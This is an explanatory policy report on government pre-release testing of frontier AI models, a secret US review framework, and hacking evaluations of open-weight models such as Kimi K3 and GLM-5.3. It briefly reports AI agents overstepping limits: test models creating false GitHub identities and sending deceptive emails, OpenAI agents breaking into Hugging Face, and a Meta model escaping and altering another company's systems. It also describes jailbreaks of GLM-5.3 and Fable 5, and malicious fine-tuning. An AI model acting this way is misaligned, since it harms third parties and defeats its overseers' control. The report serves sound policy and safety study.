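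Politico reported the likely reason on 24 September: the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models before UK access*, a senior official called this "our policy with every new frontier model" and said the White House wanted to secure American systems first. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic had launched Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, described this as the second time that month that Anthropic had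 declined to submit a model.

The loss of access was partial and seems to have been short. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited weeks of work with the US government and the developers to keep early access, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. In November the institute tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 and a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI confirmed the GPT-6.2 Astra test, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that Narayan was confident access would continue, but warned that a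 country reliant on someone else's technology must be clear-eyed about how permanent any arrangement is.

The White House has a reasonable argument for testing first, because a model that finds flaws in American hospitals' software is safer when fewer people have access to it until the hospitals have fixed those flaws. But if US officials take the full 30 days with a nearly finished model, British testers can't start until the trusted partners do, so the developer must either postpone the launch or let the British finish testing after it. The two governments could avoid this by testing at the same time.

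The sequence also gives priority to the weaker institution. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to a November Associated Press story in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. In April the government hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. CAISI has also stopped publishing its research and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the AP that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

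Some observers think closer ties to the president could bring CAISI more money and influence. Closer ties could also make it harder for CAISI's testers to contradict the officials who negotiate a release. Testers from a second government are useful for that reason, as UK AISI's early jailbreak of Fable 5 showed.

### The accord of September and its deadlines

While the framework stayed secret, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a public agreement on 29 September, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of control that each company promised: the company monitors its models in training and in use, a separate internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again,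 and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

The accord covers more kinds of danger than the order, since the companies agreed to watch for biological and chemical dangers as well as hacking. It is otherwise looser. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. The auditor checks whether a company's controls work as the company intended, so a company that intended only weak controls could pass. The accord does not assign models to risk classes or require a company to hold one back.

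On 3 December administration officials met the companies to set dates, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have the board committee meet. The auditors may therefore start a month before there are agreed minimum standards to audit against.

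### Licence or invitation

Critics on the left and the right call the arrangement licensing in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, bases this argument on the sequence of events. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models off the market. Two weeks later OpenAI, which had seen this happen, "voluntarily" limited GPT-5.6 and fully launched it only after officials were satisfied. The government had thus influenced which requirements the model had to meet, who got it first and when everyone else did, which are the decisions a licensing office makes.

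The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes an FDA-style licensing agency for AI but considers the present informal arrangement worse in some ways. A licensing agency must usually publish its reasons, stay within the powers Congress gave it and allow appeals. Under the present arrangement, a developer doesn't know what would make a model too dangerous or safe enough to release.

The order's text supports the other side. Frazier, who had earlier proposed a similar voluntary trial period with former White House adviser Dean Ball, described Section 3 in Lawfare as "conspicuously hands-off". A second article in Just Security adds that Trump could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit without statutory authority, and that courts would have stopped him. That is a good argument against a formal permit, but it offers companies little protection from an informal one. A company that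 grants a request has no order to challenge, and the lawsuit over the Fable 5 restrictions ended without a ruling.

The events of June prove somewhat less than the critics claim, since they don't show that the government punishes companies for refusing to volunteer for testing. By its own account, which the Cato Institute repeats, Anthropic had worked with officials to test Fable 5 and received assurances that the model was safe. Commerce then acted on a reported jailbreak.

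Officials' statements are better evidence of a threat, including Kessler's warning in July to companies that bypass the voluntary tests. In the autumn Emil Michael, vice-chair of a new White House task force on AI, said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*. Given that possible penalty, a large developer would be reckless to treat the test as optional. The test is optional or unavailable for small companies whose models the government has no interest in seeing.

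The system is open to the same abuse whatever anyone calls it. The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart. The Center would let the president restrict a model temporarily, but only with public disclosure, access to the courts and a possible override by Congress. Those limits address Cato's complaints better than a promise that the system is voluntary.

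### Secret questions and secret rules

The case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark itself. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to do badly on them to avoid the label. The answers could also end up in the model's training data by accident and distort its score. Some useful tasks may involve unrepaired flaws, and publishing those would help attackers.

Semafor offers a different justification. It argues that private companies know more about AI safety than the government does and that no test can certify a model as safe, so the scheme's main value is to give the government a head start. An early look at a strong hacking model could help American spies as well as American defenders, and they would want to keep that private. The same article concedes that nobody approves medicines or tests cars in secret, and that secrecy does not inspire confidence. If the head start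 is the real purpose, the NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones and may want to use the abilities it is supposed to rate.

Neither argument justifies keeping everything secret. The White House could state which office decides, how long it has, what a covered developer should do and who can be a trusted partner without revealing any test items. Publishing the exact threshold is harder to justify, because developers could then aim just below it, but officials could at least describe the kind of attack they have in mind, as Anthropic does for its Tier 2.

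Smaller companies also have to guess what the framework contains, while large companies have seen it and three of them commented on a draft. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) objects that this secrecy favors established companies. In September, a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked for the framework to be published. Firms that work with open weights told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that look government-approved.

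The Federation of American Scientists proposes two fixes that would keep the benchmark secret. First, the Defense Department would appoint outside assessors from federally funded research and development centers, non-profit institutions that work mainly for the government. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They already have secure facilities and experience with the agencies concerned, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Agencies would still make the final decision. Second, NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

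The second proposal, to publish the criteria, would take little effort and is overdue. Officials and Anthropic had already quarrelled over which organisations could use Mythos, and published criteria would have given both sides a standard to refer to. The assessors would be a more limited improvement. They could catch technical mistakes that the NSA misses, and they have no stake in a developer's sales. But they depend on government contracts, several of them from the department that includes the NSA, so they are less independent of the officials whose work they would check. Their reports might also stay secret. Their review would have to fit into the same 30 days, which would be tight unless they worked alongside the agencies from the start.

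### What a test of hacking leaves out

Suppose a second version of Alder is rated 2 for hacking and 4 for biology. The developer's scheme would bar anyone outside the company from using it, but Section 3 might not cover it, because the benchmark measures only hacking. President Biden's definition had also included biological weapons.

The gap may be narrower in practice, because the phrase "national security risks" in the leaked definition could include biology, and CAISI's agreements cover national security in general. But the phrase is undefined, so developers can't base plans on it. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a bill two members of Congress introduced in November would make NSA review mandatory and extend it to chemical, biological and radiological weapons.

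Hacking benchmarks also become outdated quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes tests of three OpenAI models on the network with their hacking safeguards off. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had worried the White House in June, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, typically in about 15 hours and for $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A stronger successor can't beat that success rate, so testers can now compare models on this network only by speed and cost. Trump told agencies to "maintain" their benchmark as well as develop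 it, and at this pace they may have to replace much of it several times a year.

Ability is only part of what makes a release dangerous. A benchmark of ability does not measure how easily users can get past a model's safeguards, which was the issue in the June dispute over Fable, or what a model does without being asked. In July UK AISI gave Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol internet access during hacking tests and turned off key safety classifiers. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5, according to Nolan. They created false identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. UK AISI traced the actions to a few connected behaviours, so they are not 19 separate failures. They still show that testing a model can itself cause harm.

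A test shortly before release also comes too late if the developer already uses the model internally. An unreleased OpenAI model was involved when the company's agents (AI systems that act on their own) broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. The order gives developers a way to show officials a model under development, but companies at the August briefing heard that officials prefer to see finished ones.

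The framework's largest omission is open-weight models, which officials deliberately left out. They added that nothing in it should restrict such models once developers have released them. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), considers the framework the wrong tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 because it relies on voluntary cooperation. His argument explains the exclusion of foreign developers, but officials could invite American developers of open-weight models as easily as they invited OpenAI. Currently, an American company with a strong hacking model faces a government review only if it keeps the weights on its own computers instead of publishing them.

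## Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3: assessing models that anyone can download

The White House left open-weight models out of its framework, but British and American government testers still examine them. In July 2026 they tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, before anyone could download it. Moonshot released it as a hosted model on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability on 23 July, and Moonshot published the weights on 27 July.

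### One week of testing

The institutes used two tests. One of them, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks based on recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. In each task, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. Models earn partial credit for intermediate stages, such as crashing V8. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target.

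The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: tasks ending in code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones: average step reached | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
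| The Last Ones: complete attacks | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

K3 did better than Z.AI's GLM-5.2, which was the open-weight model with the strongest hacking skills in June. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and earned 24% of the credit on ExploitBench, while K3 earned 32%.

The difference between 0 and 20 exploits is far too large to be due to chance, although a model with a true success rate of up to 7% could plausibly fail 41 times in a row. The single complete attack, one success in ten, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker who can retry freely needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of success, compared with three for a model that succeeds 60% of the time.

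Real attackers can't retry so freely, because failed attempts may alert the victim. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders had deliberately left a route open. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

For these tests, the institutes switched off the US models' external safeguards. They didn't need to for K3, because its safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. The table therefore compares what the models can do, and it understates K3's performance relative to the guarded versions that US companies offer the public.

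The institutes called their results preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so they based K3's overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone and gave it a wider margin of error than other models' scores. They published nothing on biology or chemistry. UK AISI planned to run its usual tests for open models on K3 only after the weights were public, when the results could no longer affect the decision to release them.

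### What a worse result would have changed

If the institutes had found that K3 matched Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public since April, they could have asked Moonshot to wait, but neither could have ordered a Chinese company to do so. Officials in Washington could have threatened penalties. According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), the Trump administration reportedly considered trade restrictions on Moonshot after the K3 announcement, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Such threats might work on a company that wants American customers, but four days is very little time to negotiate.

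The institutes could also have warned defenders. In four days a bank can install patches it has been putting off and disconnect machines that don't need to be online, but it can't search all its software for unknown flaws. A public warning would also have told criminals which model to download. The institutes would have done better to warn the owners of important software privately and publish the full results later.

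Even those four days depended on Moonshot's choice to offer hosted access first. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, about three weeks later. CAISI could download that model, run it on its own servers and test it more thoroughly than K3, but the results came too late to inform the main decision, whether to publish the weights. A developer could avoid this problem by giving testers the weights privately several weeks before publishing them.

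### A competitor tests GLM-5.3

Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3, was considerably better at hacking. Z.AI announced it on 14 August 2026, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported then that the company had trained it specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.AI published the weights later that month, after a short delay for safety work.

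Anthropic then tested the model and compared it with Mythos Preview, reporting the results on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%), a difference that could easily be chance. These rates don't fit well with those in the joint assessment, where the leading US models succeeded on about half of the tasks. The two teams may have tested different models or run them differently, so the figures are mainly useful for comparing models within the same study.

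On Anthropic's own, harder test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, compared with 6 for Mythos Preview and none for K3, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. These numbers are also small, but they suggest that GLM-5.3 has an ability that K3 lacked a month earlier.

Anthropic's researchers also worked with GLM-5.3 directly. In one session, described in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026), the model found several unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer. The model worked for a day and needed less than an hour of a researcher's attention. In another session, a smaller version called GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into an exploit in eight hours, for $20.40.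 The researchers knew what to ask for and how to recognise a working exploit, so these sessions don't show how far a novice would get.

GLM-5.3 refuses openly malicious requests, but Anthropic got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This comparison somewhat overstates Claude's resistance to misuse, because UK AISI got malicious answers from Fable 5 within hours by other means. The more lasting difference is that anyone who has downloaded a model can remove its refusals. Other developers released altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days.

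Anthropic competes with Z.AI, sells only closed models and was preparing to go public when it published these results, so it had a commercial reason to portray a free rival model as dangerous. But it also had to admit that this model nearly matched one that Anthropic had, five months earlier, considered too dangerous to release.

Testers without that interest support much of the account. CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security firm Irregular reported that the model completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once and refused none of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test, according to The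 Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. GLM-5.3 therefore came close to one of the best models of April on some tasks, but not to the best models of the autumn.

### How far open models trail

Testers estimate an open-weight model's lag by finding an older closed model that performs about as well and counting the months between the two releases. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI's estimates range from four to eight months, but they cover different models and abilities. The estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, comes from National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

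| Tester | Open-weight model | Ability | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 months |
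| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |

The institutes agree more than the range suggests, as both rate GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6 on hacking. Opus 4.6 was released in February. GLM-5.2 lagged further on long attacks, which require keeping to a plan over many steps, but UK AISI considers that evidence weaker because it has few simulated networks to test models on. UK AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lags may be slightly shorter.

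UK AISI warned that its figures could not be used to predict whether open models would make the same large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3 nearly matched that jump on Anthropic's exploit tests about four and a half months after Mythos Preview.

The open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts make up for a low success rate if the attacker has many possible victims, but not if DeepSeek always fails at the same step.

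### How much time the lag gives defenders

If developers restrict only hosted models, defenders have roughly the length of the lag before attackers can download something similar. They can't use all of that time for repairs, because vetted organisations need time to start using the restricted model, and hospitals and companies need time to install the patches.

If maintainers repair r flaws a day, the lag is L days, starting takes s days and installing a patch takes i days, then the number of flaws closed before the open model arrives is

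r × (L − s − i).

Partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws. Suppose there are exactly 10,000 to fix. The other figures in this example are invented: repairs take 30 days to start, proceed at 60 a day, and take 30 days to install.

| Lag | Flaws closed in time | Flaws still open |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (120 days) | 3,600 | 6,400 |
| 7 months (210 days) | 9,000 | 1,000 |
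| 10 months (300 days) | 10,000 | 0 |

Shortening the lag from seven months to four, a 43% cut, reduces the number of flaws closed in time by 60%, because the 60 days of delay stay the same. A government review can also reduce the time left to close flaws. If officials hold a model for 30 days before its partners get it, and developers of open models keep working meanwhile, the number of flaws closed in the four-month case drops from 3,600 to 1,800. Officials could limit the loss by letting some defenders start during the review.

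Defenders would repair the worst flaws first, so the calculation is too pessimistic in that respect. It is also too optimistic in assuming that nobody steals the restricted model or gets past the safeguards on a public version in the meantime. Faster patching would help as much as a longer lag. If maintainers doubled their repairs to 120 a day, they would close 7,200 flaws in the four-month case.

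Once an open equivalent appears, keeping the hosted model restricted has little defensive value. Security staff without special access can download the open model too, but they can't use the better hosted one.

However, the restriction may lengthen the lag. US officials accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models. If distillation is an important shortcut, those developers will find it harder to catch up with a model that few people can query.

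It may also drive customers away. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* describes companies that became interested in open models after the US government restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June. The combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. But the government didn't restrict Fable 5 until 12 June, so most of that decline probably had other causes, such as price.

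### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The marginal risk of releasing a model is, in principle, the expected harm if the developer publishes it minus the expected harm if the developer doesn't. It depends on how many people would misuse the model and how much damage they could do before defenders respond, as well as on uplift.

How much hacking ability a model adds depends on what the assessor compares it with. K3 added a moderate amount compared with GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download, but none compared with the best US models. The relevant baseline is what attackers can get, and they couldn't freely use those US models without safeguards. Mythos Preview already existed before GLM-5.3, but only vetted organisations had it, so GLM-5.3 added a good deal by this measure.

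Comparing each model only with the previous one can hide a large total increase in expected harm. Suppose regulators intervene only when a model raises expected harm by more than 15% over the previous one, and each model raises it by 10%. After eight releases, expected harm has more than doubled (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14), but regulators have never intervened. They could avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the models available at the beginning of the year.

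A developer may argue that someone else will soon publish an equally capable model. If a rival would publish one a month later anyway, releasing now adds only one month of harm. This argument is reasonable when the rival's plans are firm, but much weaker when every developer uses it about the others, since then all of them publish and none accepts responsibility.

The comparison should also include the benefits of downloadable models. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents, but American models blocked the work because it looked like an attack, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2. Trusted access could have met the same need, but only if Hugging Face had arranged it before the break-in.

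### Monitoring, prohibition and review

The US government adopted the marginal-risk approach in July 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised the Biden administration not to restrict open weights yet. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence, and remain able to act if the risks grew. The advice suited the evidence at the time, because the best open models were far less capable at hacking than today's.

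K3 shows the weakness of monitoring open models one by one, since the weights are usually public by the time the evidence is good. But because open models trail the best closed ones by about four to seven months, officials who measure the closed models already know roughly what people will soon be able to download. They could decide in advance how to respond to an open model at the level of Mythos Preview, and begin patching as soon as a closed model reaches that level.

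In July 2026 companies feared that Washington would move from monitoring to prohibition. On 24 July Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared an open letter from 25 companies (Lichtenberg, Fortune, 2026). The letter soon had more than 70 signers, and by 2 August it had 235 (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Google and OpenAI signed even though most of their models are closed, but Anthropic did not (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026).

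The signers conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes their argument that defenders need models comparable to attackers'. They also argued that open models make it easier to find and fix vulnerabilities, and that closed models aren't automatically safe, since outsiders can break in or misuse them. Many signers have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft and Amazon rent those chips out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied days later that open weights seemed at least as likely to hinder the development of safeguards as to help it.

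The letter is persuasive against a general ban, which would remove harmless models along with dangerous ones, but it deals less with whether someone should test a model before publication. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, agrees that a ban on open models would be "a terrible idea" but objects to exempting them from the White House's reviews. He cites Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing them should exempt the new model from the tests that its predecessor would face.

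Reviewers can rate an open model without its safeguards, which addresses the usual objection that review is pointless because users can remove whatever safeguards the reviewers approved. If the model is harmless enough without them, the developer can publish it, and if not, the developer can still withhold the weights. MacCarthy gives a weaker answer to the objection, that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, for instance by fine-tuning them. This is only partly convincing, because a company hosting a closed model can respond when that happens, while a developer that has published the weights can't.

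Deciding what to do with a model that fails is harder. MacCarthy thinks a review would be ineffective without a ban on failed models, so he ends up supporting prohibition, though only for particular models. The signers might accept a narrow ban if the tests were public and few models failed, but they would have good reason to resist one that depended on a secret threshold like the NSA's.

### What a state can control after publication

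Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work once weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints. A government can put pressure on the sites that distribute a model, the companies that rent out computers to run it, and the businesses that use it.

*Download sites* are the easiest to reach and to replace. Hugging Face is subject to US law and could remove a model within hours. But as the copying example showed, removing 90% of the copies hardly slows the spread of a file. MacCarthy compares a ban on dangerous models with laws against guns and copyright infringement, which reduce harm even though criminals break them. The comparison is fair for casual misuse but less reassuring about an organised group, which needs only one copy from a foreign site. Sharma adds that a ban on downloading may not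 be lawful in the United States.

Hosting sites could still usefully delete versions of a model altered to remove its refusals. An unskilled attacker would then have to find a copy elsewhere or alter the model without help, and honest users of the original would lose nothing. Some security researchers use altered models to simulate attacks, so a site might instead restrict these versions to verified researchers.

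Cloud providers matter because large models need many scarce chips. The Trump administration was reportedly considering an order that would make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such an order would end most public services that run K3 or GLM-5.3 in the United States, including those that screen requests for abuse. But a customer can also rent bare computers and load the model privately, and the provider may not know which model is running.

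In November BIS issued an interim rule on remote access to advanced American chips. Overseas data centres will have to do more to limit access and will face restrictions on serving companies based in countries such as China, Russia and Iran, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. The rule restricts who can rent the chips but not which models they run, so a criminal group could still use GLM-5.3 by renting through a respectable-looking company elsewhere. Small models weaken this kind of control further. GLM-5.3-Flash, the cheaper and lighter version, still produced a working exploit in Anthropic's test.

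*Commercial users* are the easiest group to control, because they have offices, contracts and lawyers. Sharma notes that every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models works through the government's own purchases. The annual defence bill of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models within 30 days. Developers also have some legal power. Moonshot's licence for K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with the company, and that agreement could in principle require them to screen requests.

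Rules for commercial users would reduce accidents, such as an agent damaging other companies' systems, because businesses mostly obey the law. They would do little about deliberate attacks, because attackers would keep their copies of the models. The rules could also be costly. Chinese models handled about 61% of the text that passed through OpenRouter in mid-2026, according to National Law Review, so a sudden ban would force many American firms to replace software that works.

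China had more control over K3 and GLM-5.3 than any other country because it could have stopped their developers from publishing the weights. On 16 October its government proposed export controls on advanced AI technologies, including very large models. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, so the controls would apply to transfers of the technology itself. The White House framework has the opposite coverage. Chinese companies must already register exports of the listed technologies while officials finish the rules. However, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), what counts as an export is less clear for an AI model than for a physical good.

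## Developers that test and limit models before publishing the weights

Developers exercise most of their control over an open-weight model in their last decisions before publication. The risk class they choose has to remain accurate for years, while users modify the weights and connect the model to tools that didn't exist at release. Since 2025, several developers have changed how they choose the class.

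### Training gpt-oss to do harm

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models named gpt-oss. Its researchers had first tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could, a process that Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, while letting it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

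According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI tested whether an attacker could bring the larger model up to High, the lower of the two danger levels in its Preparedness Framework. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that an attacker couldn't, even with training methods as good as OpenAI's own. The maliciously trained model also did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below High.

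OpenAI also asked whether the release would advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that gpt-oss might add slightly to what was available. OpenAI published the original weights but did not release the altered versions.

This was a harder test than rating a model without its safeguards, as in the Alder example, because OpenAI's researchers also trained the model to do harm. Even so, they measured only the minimum risk, because an attacker may have better data, such as a state laboratory's unpublished results, and can use training methods invented after 2025. Bengio and colleagues add that attackers can study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, a danger that testing the open model by itself would miss.

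OpenAI's gpt-oss now adds almost nothing to what hackers can do, because GLM-5.3 is far more capable. For the same reason, OpenAI's reassuring 2025 result can't be applied to today's open models, and each needs its own worst-case test.

Worst-case assessment has since spread more in guidance than in practice. The Singapore Consensus made it a research priority. Toh and Jain propose giving a model the broadest access its tier permits only if it meets that tier's safety requirements, including safeguards that survive adversarial fine-tuning. The Chinese developers discussed below have mostly taken other precautions.

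### How much testing is enough

A developer that wants to publish a model's weights has to finish testing the model first. In an invented example, the model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and publishing a dangerous model would cause $2 billion of harm. Each month of testing catches 60% of the dangers that earlier tests missed, but a month's delay costs $20 million.

| Month of testing | Chance of danger at the start | Expected harm avoided | Worth the delay? |
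|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | $60 million | Yes |
| Second | 2.1% | $25 million | Yes, narrowly |
| Third | 0.8% | $10 million | No |

The developer should therefore test for two months and then publish. The table probably overstates the benefit of the second month, because testers who missed a danger once tend to miss it again for the same reason. Bringing in different testers would help more than giving the first team extra time.

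### Leaving hacking out of the training data

A developer can also try to make the weights themselves less dangerous. In October 2026 Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, and said it would publish the weights by 4 November. According to The Indian Express, the company had removed hacking-related data from the model's training text and from the environments where it practised tasks, but kept the material for general coding. Two months earlier, Z.AI had done roughly the opposite by training GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws.

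Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without these measures. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting flaws in a controlled environment, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% and the unfiltered version scored 90.5%.

The filtered model lost only about a tenth of its score, but if the score is the share of tasks completed, the failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. In an attack with five steps, each as hard as a typical task and with one try per step, the unfiltered model would succeed 61% of the time (0.905⁵) and the filtered one 35% (0.81⁵).

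But an attacker who has a copy of the weights can often try again. If attempts are independent, at least one of two tries with the filtered model succeeds 96% of the time, a higher rate than one try with the unfiltered model gives. The real figure is lower because the filtered model will fail at some tasks however many times it is run. Still, data removal of this kind seems to slow attacks more than it prevents them, and it should help most where a failed attempt alerts the victim.

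The model unsurprisingly kept much of its skill at finding flaws, since this mostly takes a close understanding of code and Moonshot wanted a model that was good at code. Dangerous abilities may be easier to separate from useful ones in biology, because a developer of a specialised model can leave particular viruses out of the training data and keep the rest.

K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor, K3, so the filtering only reduced the improvement. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a modest promise because the best closed models were well ahead of any open one, so a developer could keep that promise while publishing the strongest open hacking model in the world. For defenders, it matters more whether K3.1 Pro surpassed GLM-5.3, which attackers could already download, and a comparison with K3 can't show that.

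Nobody outside Moonshot had verified the scores when the company announced them. Government testers can measure the published model, for instance on ExploitBench, where K3 had built no complete exploit. To measure the effect of the filtering, they would also need the unfiltered version, which only Moonshot can provide.

Testers with both versions could also measure how hard the effect is to reverse. Anyone who downloads K3.1 Pro can train it on public descriptions of software flaws, so testers should do the same and record what it costs to get the score back to 90.5%. If a few thousand dollars of computing is enough, one competent group could undo the filtering for everybody. That group would still have to supply data and practice tasks, which is more work than removing refusals from a model that already has the skill.

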